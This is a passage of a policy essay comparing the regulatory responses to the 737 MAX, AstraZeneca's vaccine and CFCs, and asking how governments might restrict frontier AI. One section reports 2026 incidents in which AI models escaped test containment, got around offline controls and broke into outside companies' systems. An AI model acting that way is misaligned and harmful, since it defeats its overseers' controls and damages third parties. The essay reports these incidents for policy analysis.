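The United States, which makes the aircraft, acted last, as the theory of industrial stakes would predict. Boeing's chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump, according to Fortune (2019). On 12 March the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to its log of statements (FAA, 2021).

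The FAA's explanation is that it required more proof. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, its acting head, Elwell (2019), told Congress that no airline, pilot or foreign regulator had given the agency data that justified a grounding until the investigators found similarities between the two crashes. At an earlier hearing, reported by WFIT (2019), he described the United States and Canada as the first countries to ground the aircraft "with data". Ireland, by contrast, stopped the flights because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder, according to the Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019).

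Canada helps to separate the two explanations because it has a similar standard of proof to the United States but doesn't make the 737 MAX. Eighteen Canadians died in the Ethiopian crash, yet Canada waited until 13 March to act, the same day as the United States. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, later told a parliamentary committee that nobody knew at first whether the cause was a fault, a pilot's error or terrorism, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2020).

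However, Canada needed much less time with the evidence than the FAA. PaxEx.Aero, an aviation news site, reports that the satellite-tracking company Aireon gave its data to the FAA on 11 March. Canada asked for the same data late on 12 March and decided the next morning, although Garneau warned that the similarity was "not conclusive", according to Wings magazine.

The FAA had technical reasons for its slowness. A later review by the US transport department's inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, found that the raw data were hard to compare with those from the Lion Air crash. Early information about the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS might not have caused the crash. But the review also found that some FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended a grounding. NBC San Diego reports that one engineer's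 preliminary estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. If that risk was spread evenly, waiting two days carried about a 1% chance of another crash, or rather less once most of the world's fleet was grounded.

The standard of proof therefore explains most of the gap between North America and Europe, while Boeing's importance may explain part of the FAA's extra two days with the satellite data. The FAA's own reputation was also at stake. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it as safe, and other countries usually rely on that judgment. Grounding the MAX would cast doubt on the FAA's own approval, which would be embarrassing even if the agency didn't care about Boeing's profits.

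Countries did not need a rival manufacturer to ground the aircraft early. Europe has Airbus and China was developing its own airliner, but Australia, New Zealand and Vietnam also acted before the United States and had no competing airliner to sell. China also had a lot to lose as a customer, since its airlines and leasing companies operated 96 of the aircraft, according to MPR News' *Growing number of Boeing Max 8 planes grounded after crash* (2019).

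The United States had a very large industrial stake in the MAX, but this delayed its decision to ground the aircraft by only a day or two. The FAA then kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the design and the agency had approved new pilot training. China was the first country to ground the MAX and one of the last to let it fly again, in January 2023.

### Which countries dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine

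In early 2021 doctors in several European countries reported blood clots in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. By 10 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. Within a week, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine. On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the dates below come from *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, a comparison of eight countries.

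| Country | Suspended in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 11 March | Dropped the vaccine in April |
| Norway | 11 March | Dropped the vaccine in May |
| France | 15 March | Resumed on 19 March for people aged 55 and over |
| Germany, Italy | 15 March | Resumed on 19 March; age limits followed |
| Spain | 15 March | Resumed on 24 March with an age limit |
| Sweden | 16 March | Resumed on 25 March for older people |
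| Hungary | Never | Continued |
| United Kingdom | Never | Advised from 7 April that people under 30 be offered another vaccine |

France, Germany, Italy and Spain all suspended the vaccine on the same day, and three of them resumed the day after the EMA's announcement. Their decisions were not independent, so counting them as four separate tests would overstate the evidence.

Whether restricting a vaccine saves lives depends on both how soon a substitute will be available and how common infection is. Suppose a vaccine kills 2 of every million people who receive it, and another vaccine will be available in a month. If 1 person in 1,000 catches the virus during that month, and 1 in 1,000 of those infected dies, waiting leads to one death per million and is safer. If infections are five times as common, waiting leads to five deaths per million, and taking the first vaccine is safer. The same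 is true if the infection rate stays at its original level but the wait is five months. Because COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people, the same calculation can support giving them the vaccine and withholding it from the young.

The Danish health authority explained that the epidemic was under control, that most of the people at greatest risk were already vaccinated, and that Denmark had vaccines other than AstraZeneca's. Norway's public health institute advised that younger Norwegians faced a greater risk of dying from the AstraZeneca vaccine than from the disease. Both countries could stop using the vaccine, but their vaccination campaigns would be slower.

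But other Nordic countries in a similar position kept AstraZeneca's vaccine. *The quantification of vaccine uptake in the Nordic countries* shows that Pfizer's vaccine was the most widely used in Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Iceland also had very few infections that spring, yet it continued to give AstraZeneca's vaccine to older people. A good substitute and a mild epidemic made it easier to drop the vaccine, but did not determine whether a country would. Regulators also had to decide how much weight to give a rare harm they would cause themselves, compared with virus deaths they failed to prevent.

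At first sight, national stake seems to explain why Britain never suspended the vaccine, which researchers at Oxford University developed. *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events* reports that on 18 March the British regulator thought the evidence did not suggest the vaccine caused clots, while the EMA thought a link was possible. As with the 737 MAX, the regulator in the product's home country took the more favorable view of uncertain evidence.

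Britain also depended heavily on the vaccine. *Erring on the side of rare events* reports that it had given more than 20 million first doses by the end of March, and counts 168 cases of rare clots and 32 deaths, or about 8 cases and 1.6 deaths per million first doses. Stopping would have badly slowed the vaccination campaign, so British officials had good reason to continue even if they cared nothing for national prestige. Hungary, which had no part in developing the vaccine, also kept using it during a severe wave of infections. Sweden suspended it, although AstraZeneca is a British-Swedish company. Dependence on the vaccine fits these three countries' decisions better than national pride or profit does.

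### Why the largest producer banned CFC sprays first

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Their warning was about future harm, and there had been no accident for the public to see, but governments everywhere could read the same research.

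The United States had a great deal to lose from restricting CFCs. The chemical company DuPont had over half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports a DuPont spokesman's estimate that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. Yet in the late 1970s the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, while European governments rejected this approach and let companies such as Britain's ICI continue.

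A simple theory of industrial stakes predicts the reverse. Substitutes can't explain the difference either, because other propellants for spray cans were available on both sides of the Atlantic. The clearest difference was pressure from outside the industry. American consumers began avoiding CFC sprays, and in 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned the sprays, New York required warning labels, and politicians in a dozen states introduced bills. By the time the federal government acted, much of the market was already disappearing, so the ban cost producers less than it would have two years earlier. The states gave campaigners more places to win, much as Kriesi's theory of open institutions suggests.

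The ban also changed what American producers wanted from later rules. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while their European competitors kept selling CFCs for aerosols. DuPont therefore had a strong reason to want any further limits to apply to everyone.

### Did substitutes change DuPont's mind?

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half by the end of the century. In the popular account, DuPont changed sides because it had substitutes ready, and the US government followed.

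Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, rejects this. He argues that companies proved the alternatives viable after governments had agreed on the cuts, and did so because they expected restrictions. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that DuPont had identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chemical can be known for years before it is commercially viable. DuPont had identified several alternatives by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research when political pressure faded in the early 1980s. It would probably have continued if the substitutes had been profitable without regulation.

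DuPont expected the new chemicals to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted the old ones. But consumers would pay only slightly more for finished products. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, the substitute would add $8–18 to the price. DuPont could therefore replace a barely profitable product with a more profitable one, if its competitors also had to stop selling CFCs.

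The main change between 1980 and 1986 was the threat of regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By mid-1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFC production, and DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's scientists calculated that growing production would significantly deplete ozone. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, attributes the company's changing position to the best available science. This explains its decision in March 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, days after a major scientific report, more convincingly than its shift in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about what had caused the hole.

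The EPA was demanding strict limits on CFCs before DuPont came to support limits, so the US government did not get the idea from the company. DuPont also wanted a much slower transition than the agency did. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". But the Reagan administration had earlier been unsympathetic to wider CFC rules, and support from DuPont, the largest producer, probably made it easier for the administration to back a treaty. European producers accepted limits more reluctantly, suspecting that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

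The CFC case therefore supports a modified version of the theory that rival producers help to bring about restrictions. After Chernobyl, nuclear power's rivals were coal, oil and gas companies, whereas DuPont made both CFCs and their replacements. Such a company can switch from opposing a restriction to supporting it, but may do so only once it expects to be restricted anyway.

### How the deciding body changes which factors count

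The three cases test some of the five factors much better than others.

| Factor | 737 MAX | AstraZeneca's vaccine | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic industrial stake | Testable; a short delay at most | Hard to separate from dependence on the vaccine | Testable; did not prevent the first ban |
| Substitutes | Not testable; airlines everywhere had other aircraft | Testable together with infection levels | Testable for DuPont's shift, not for the aerosol ban |
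| Opposition movement | Not testable | Not testable | Testable; pressure was stronger in the United States |
| Veto points | Not testable; one agency could act alone | Barely testable | Some evidence that American states gave campaigners access |
| Electoral timing | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable without comparing election dates |

Green parties and elections had little chance to affect the aircraft decisions, because no parliament voted and no party could make the grounding a condition of joining a coalition. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its order on 12 March, and it took effect across the EU that evening. The decisions depended on how much proof the regulator required and whether it treated missing evidence as a reason to ground the aircraft or to let it keep flying.

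Fast decisions can still be political. Merkel reacted to Fukushima as quickly as Canada grounded the MAX, but she was a party leader with a state election approaching. An agency official with the same power would have had less reason to fear voters and more reason to fear blame for a wrong technical judgment. Many decisions fall between these two cases. An elected minister announced Canada's grounding, and Trump announced the American one himself, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019).

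Regulators can usually stop a particular product much more easily than a whole technology. The FAA could ground one model of aircraft while airlines flew others, and the Danish health authority could drop one vaccine and continue with the rest. These narrow decisions cost far less than closing a country's reactors, which helps explain why so many governments made them within days. Broader restrictions generally involve legislatures. The Montreal Protocol needed approval from the US Senate, which voted for it unanimously in 1988, after the largest American producer of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped opposing it.

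## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

After an AI disaster, a government could ban one use of AI, much as aviation regulators grounded one model of aircraft. It could also limit frontier AI as a whole, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The nuclear record is mainly evidence about the broader kind of decision. To apply it, a forecaster needs an observable AI equivalent for each of the five factors.

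| Factor | What a forecaster could check before a disaster |
|---|---|
| Domestic industrial stake | Jobs, revenue and investment in companies that build frontier models, chips and data centers; military use |
| Substitutes | Price and quality of the next-best way to do the same work |
| Opposition movement | Groups already campaigning for limits on AI, and any large party allied with them |
| Veto points and default | Whether developers need permission to train or release a model, and who must agree to change that |
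| Electoral timing | Months until the next election, and whether the governing party's own voters want limits |

A country that builds frontier models has a different stake from one that only uses them. Reactor exporters such as France and South Korea did not restrict nuclear power soon after Fukushima, while Italy and Taiwan, which relied on foreign designs, turned against it. If AI follows this pattern, countries without a major developer would be more likely to restrict it, even if their companies use it just as heavily.

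### What could replace a frontier model

Older models, systems built for one task, human labor and foreign models could each do some of a frontier model's work. Suppose frontier models are worth $100 billion a year more to a country than the next-best alternatives, and $2 billion of that comes from letting them test computer security unsupervised. Banning that use would cost at most $2 billion a year, while withdrawing the models would cost $100 billion. Narrow restrictions should therefore be much more common than broad ones.

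The cost also depends on how long a restriction lasts. If models elsewhere keep improving, a company that has to use last year's model falls further behind its foreign competitors. Switching to a foreign model would avoid this, but the revenue would go abroad, and the country would still be exposed to any danger that crosses borders.

Some of these substitutes have producers who might lobby for restriction. Unions whose members compete with AI resemble the British miners' unions after Chernobyl. A developer that sells both frontier models and safer, narrower systems is more like DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs once it expected to be restricted anyway.

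### Reactors need licenses, but most models don't

A nuclear reactor needs a license to operate, but in most countries a developer can train and release an AI model without one. The United States, for example, would need a new law to create a general permit system. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a draft bill that would create one.

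This difference rules out several of the ways reactors closed without a new law. Taiwan's reactors shut when their licenses expired, and Japan's had to stop for routine inspections and then needed approval to restart. A released model has no license to expire, so opponents usually need a new decision, and every veto point gives the industry a chance to block it. In the United States, the courts are one veto point. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that a licensing system could face lawsuits based on free speech and administrative law.

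However, governments can sometimes restrict AI using powers they already have. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public and amounted to a de facto licensing regime. The default can therefore be less permissive than the lack of a licensing law suggests.

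### Rivalry, blame and copies

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private developers. Experts also disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. But much of this literature concerns weapons and treaties, so it is only indirect evidence about how a country would respond to an accident.

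AI's many uses probably make a general restriction harder to adopt and narrow ones easier. A phase-out of frontier AI would affect hospitals, banks and software companies, many of which would have reason to object. But a medical or financial regulator could forbid one use in its field without waiting for parliament to agree on a policy for all AI.

Blame is also harder to assign for an AI disaster than for a reactor accident. When a reactor explodes, its location and owner are known. If an AI system helped to cause a financial crash, investigators might have to work out whether the model was flawed, a bank used it carelessly or someone misused it deliberately. Public attention could fade before they finished, and the companies involved would have strong reasons to dispute the findings.

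The ease of copying AI models mostly affects whether a restriction would work. A government can dismantle a reactor, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Limits on future training are easier to enforce because they can target chips and data centers. Hatz notes that several proposals treat advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat bomb material.

Rivalry between states may be the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. When Germany closed its reactors, France didn't gain a decisive advantage over it. A government that believes AI will determine military and economic power has a much stronger reason to keep developing it after a disaster.

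### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this argument into a mathematical model. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the other country gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

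Going first: *L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Going second: *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A country that expects its rival to deploy compares the two payoffs. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 50% and the winner takes everything (*S* = 0). The table shows what happens when the disaster becomes four times as costly.

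| Cost of disaster to each country | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −25 | 40 | 0 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 | 0 |

In the second row, a country that deploys first expects to lose 60. It deploys anyway, because it would lose 100 if its rival deployed first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, deploying first beats deploying second whenever the prize exceeds 20, but its expected payoff is positive only when the prize exceeds 70 (first row) or 220 (second row). A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which countries race at an expected loss. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait for a prize of 120 or 420, respectively.

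Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The damage from war therefore reduces only the payoff from striking first, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It could speed the race up. If a country thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, counting a disaster as a loss of 200 adds 20 to the advantage of going first.

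### Testing the assumptions

Tan's comparison leaves out the last column of the table, where neither country deploys and each gets 0, which is much better than losing 60. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in his the rival is already accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each government can trust the other to wait. A disaster that frightened both could make that trust easier, especially if each could check what the other was doing.

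A warning can also matter in Tan's model if it changes beliefs about how likely a disaster is. Suppose an accident lowers both countries' estimate of the chance of a safe deployment from 50% to 10%. The advantage of going first then falls from 40 to 0. Tan's result concerns only how bad a disaster would be, but a real accident would probably make people revise their estimates of both its severity and its likelihood.

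The assumption that the winner takes everything matters just as much. If the second country kept 40% of the prize, the advantage of going first would again be zero. So far the leading developers' models have had similar abilities. Models from four companies broke into outside systems in tests during 2026, and one of them, OpenAI, expects many other models to have comparable abilities soon. Tan's assumption is about a future system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance, so today's close competition doesn't refute it.

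Tan also lists the assumption that both countries bear the same disaster cost as a limitation. Unequal losses alone wouldn't change his result, because each country's own loss would still appear in both of its payoffs. The result changes if a country loses more when its own system fails than when its rival's does. In the example, an extra loss of 80 for the country that caused the disaster would remove the advantage of going first.

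Developers already bear some private costs of this kind. After the 2026 incidents, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said that trust in frontier models had eroded and that customers were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Tan proposes much larger costs, with developers depositing money before deployment and forfeiting it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He would combine this with an agreement to share the prize.

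Tan's model explains why a government would refuse to halt AI better than why it would refuse to regulate it. If safety rules raised the cost of deployment from 10 to 20, going first would still have an advantage of 30, so a government could impose them and stay in the race, provided they caused little delay. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it can't show how voters, courts or a rival industry would affect the choice.

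### What Three Mile Island suggests

Three Mile Island is the best example of policy changing without a catastrophe. US safety rules became much stricter after the accident, although it injured nobody. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that one large AI accident could turn Americans against AI in a similar way.

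The article probably overstates the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. It cites an estimate that the accident was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but construction was already falling beforehand. Polls just after the accident found Americans about evenly divided, and opinion in 1984 also reflected five more years of news about nuclear power.

Several things also made the accident an effective focusing event. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The plant's owner issued reassurances that it later had to withdraw, and well over 100,000 people left the area. After a break-in at a data center, television would have much less to show, and nobody would have a reason to leave home.

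The United States already had a regulator with authority over every reactor, so the country could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress to create a licensing system. A similar AI accident would probably lead to new rules fastest where an agency already had power over developers. Elsewhere, public alarm would have to last long enough for legislators to pass a law.

### Were the incidents of 2026 a shared disaster?

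On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A German broadcaster reported the news the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), so governments outside the United States could follow it almost immediately. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later a fourth, all involving real outside systems. Meta disclosed one in August, and Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Willison (2026).

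The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline, while configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). All the models were taking cybersecurity tests at the time, and no customer was using them.

The damage was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, but reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

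The incidents also show how long it can take to explain what went wrong. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards ignoring evidence that they were not in one, and that they had acted recklessly. Its first search had missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic had the models' full records and chose to publish its findings. Outside investigators dealing with an uncooperative company would probably need longer.

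Governments everywhere learned of these events at about the same time, so they were shared, but they were too small to count as a disaster. They are more like near misses at several nuclear plants. Some US officials responded with inquiries and draft legislation, but if most governments did little, that would be weak evidence about what they would do after an AI failure that killed people or shut down a power grid. It is also hard to tell whether the incidents caused public concern. In October, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), but one poll can't show how many already thought so in June.

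Even after a much more harmful event, governments could disagree about whether AI was the cause. Suppose researchers used AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs many of the world's websites, and criminals exploited it before the sites could install a fix. Many countries would suffer harm within days, but human programmers would have introduced the flaw and criminals would have done the damage. A government could blame either group and decide not to restrict AI.

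## What would favor or block AI restrictions in the United States

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline in a single day. Bills to regulate frontier AI moved much more slowly through Congress, where many more people have to agree.

### What Washington did in 2026

The export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 on 12 June also covered Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity. They applied even to foreigners living in the United States and, according to DW, to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

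*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the order's legal basis potentially questionable, since export controls weren't designed with frontier AI in mind, and notes that Anthropic got no due process. A company might defeat such an order in court, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
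| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June |
| 6 July | Illinois governor signs a frontier AI safety law | Yes, from January 2027 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | Not a government action |
| July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | No |
| September | State lawmakers ask developers to slow down together | No |
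| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | No |

Both binding measures came before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have caused them. The later steps did not restrict anything, because none required developers to do anything.

The Kill Switch Act came closest to a direct response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it within days of the disclosure. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. Developers that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill generally covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, or about $1.4 million a day, and a daily fine of $20 million would ruin a company of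 that size. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents. These incidents include loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls "outside a designed evaluation" (Trahan's office, 2026). The models in the 2026 incidents were all taking tests, so a company could argue that the clause on deception did not apply. It would have more trouble denying loss of control once a model had broken into another company's servers.

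Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Trump announced it the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, and said it would consult the industry, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Such a group could prepare new rules or postpone the decision.

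### An industry with a large stake and no common position

All four companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 are American. If AI follows the pattern of reactor exports, the United States should therefore be among the countries least willing to restrict it. The Trump administration has presented AI as a pillar of economic growth, and AI has lifted the stock market, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Many Americans hold retirement savings in stocks, so a halt could also reduce the savings of people who neither work in the industry nor use its products.

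But a large stake did not prevent state rules. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it regulated frontier developers before New York or Illinois did. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Their laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, which costs a developer far less than a halt would. This fits Stigler's argument that an established industry can tolerate regulation much more easily than closure.

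The industry also funds both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited money on elections), wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

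Anthropic's position somewhat resembles DuPont's in 1986, because a developer that already spends heavily on safety would lose less from rules that also bind its competitors. Anthropic's support should make such rules easier to pass. We can infer little from that support about whether Anthropic would accept a halt, which would also stop its own models.

### What Americans could use instead

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after the June order, its customers could still use older models or switch to another company's. Even after the controls ended, Fable 5 handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). Losing one company's newest model was therefore bearable, at least for 19 days. Removing every frontier model would leave firms and government agencies with worse options, because they could not switch to a competitor's frontier model.

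A halt on training new models would harm users less at first than a withdrawal of existing ones. A hospital could keep the system it already had, and its loss would grow only as it missed out on the better models that would have been developed. Developers and their investors would lose out immediately.

No American industry stands to gain from AI restrictions as clearly as coal companies gained from restrictions on reactors. Power companies sell electricity to data centers, so many would lose business. Makers of smaller AI models could benefit from a rule that covered only the largest ones, but they might worry that later rules would cover them too.

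Workers are a more likely source of organized pressure. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, backed California bills to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Both unions wanted to restrict particular uses of AI in their own trades. A union with that aim has little reason to spend money campaigning for a general halt to frontier training.

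Households also compete with data centers for electricity and water, and this rivalry has produced the strongest opposition to AI so far.

### Opposition to data centers is not opposition to frontier AI

In a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026, 65% opposed building data centers in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, The Conversation, 2026). When asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten opposed a data center nearby.

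On 3 November, voters supported limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. But measures reach the ballot mostly where a conflict already exists, so the result exaggerates how consistently the whole country would vote. The count also includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

Stopping a local data center is also different from restricting frontier AI. The company can build in another county, and the people who voted against the data center may use AI every day. Local bans would slow frontier training only if so many places adopted them that developers ran out of suitable sites.

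State governments could make data center sites much scarcer. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all major locations for the industry, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A governor can oppose tax breaks and push for stricter permits without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous.

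The campaign for AI safety is smaller, though it has members in both parties. Groups such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the Kill Switch Act. In September, the lawmakers behind the three state laws called on companies to pace development under an independently verified agreement until safety research catches up (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

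Like the anti-nuclear movement before Chernobyl, these groups have proposals ready for use after a disaster. They do not yet have a major party whose voters care mainly about their issue. A disaster could unite the safety campaign with the much larger data-center movement, but only if people saw their local data centers as part of the same danger.

### What the midterms tested

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, taking seven Senate seats from the Republicans. They ended with at least 54 of the 100 seats, according to Asian Journal's *DEMOCRATS TAKE CONTROL OF CONGRESS* (2026).

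Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the races in which they spent money for or against a candidate whose side was fairly clear.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores; about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
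| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from the Public First network against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

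The New York primary was the largest fight. Micah Lasher defeated Bores, who helped write the state's frontier AI law. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation, even though Bores's defeat may look like a victory for the industry.

Party explains the other three results at least as well as AI does. All three losers were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had rewarded support for safety rules, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future backed.

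Many of the spending totals are also confusing because they combine AI with cryptocurrency. The side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. However, more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on those losses was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found just before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

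Newsweek offers more direct evidence that AI hurt candidates. It had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That count means little without the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If four-fifths of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 12.

The ratings are more useful for comparing issues. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, while Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided AI in their advertisements (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Groups that spend heavily on campaigns usually test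 their messages, so these two had probably concluded that AI policy in general would not move many votes.

Data centers may well have won Democrats some votes, mostly through electricity bills. The cost of living and corruption dominated the campaign, and Trump's approval was below 40%, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A data center that raises bills and receives a tax break is part of both issues, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. A better test would compare the swing to Democrats in similar districts with and without a data-center dispute.

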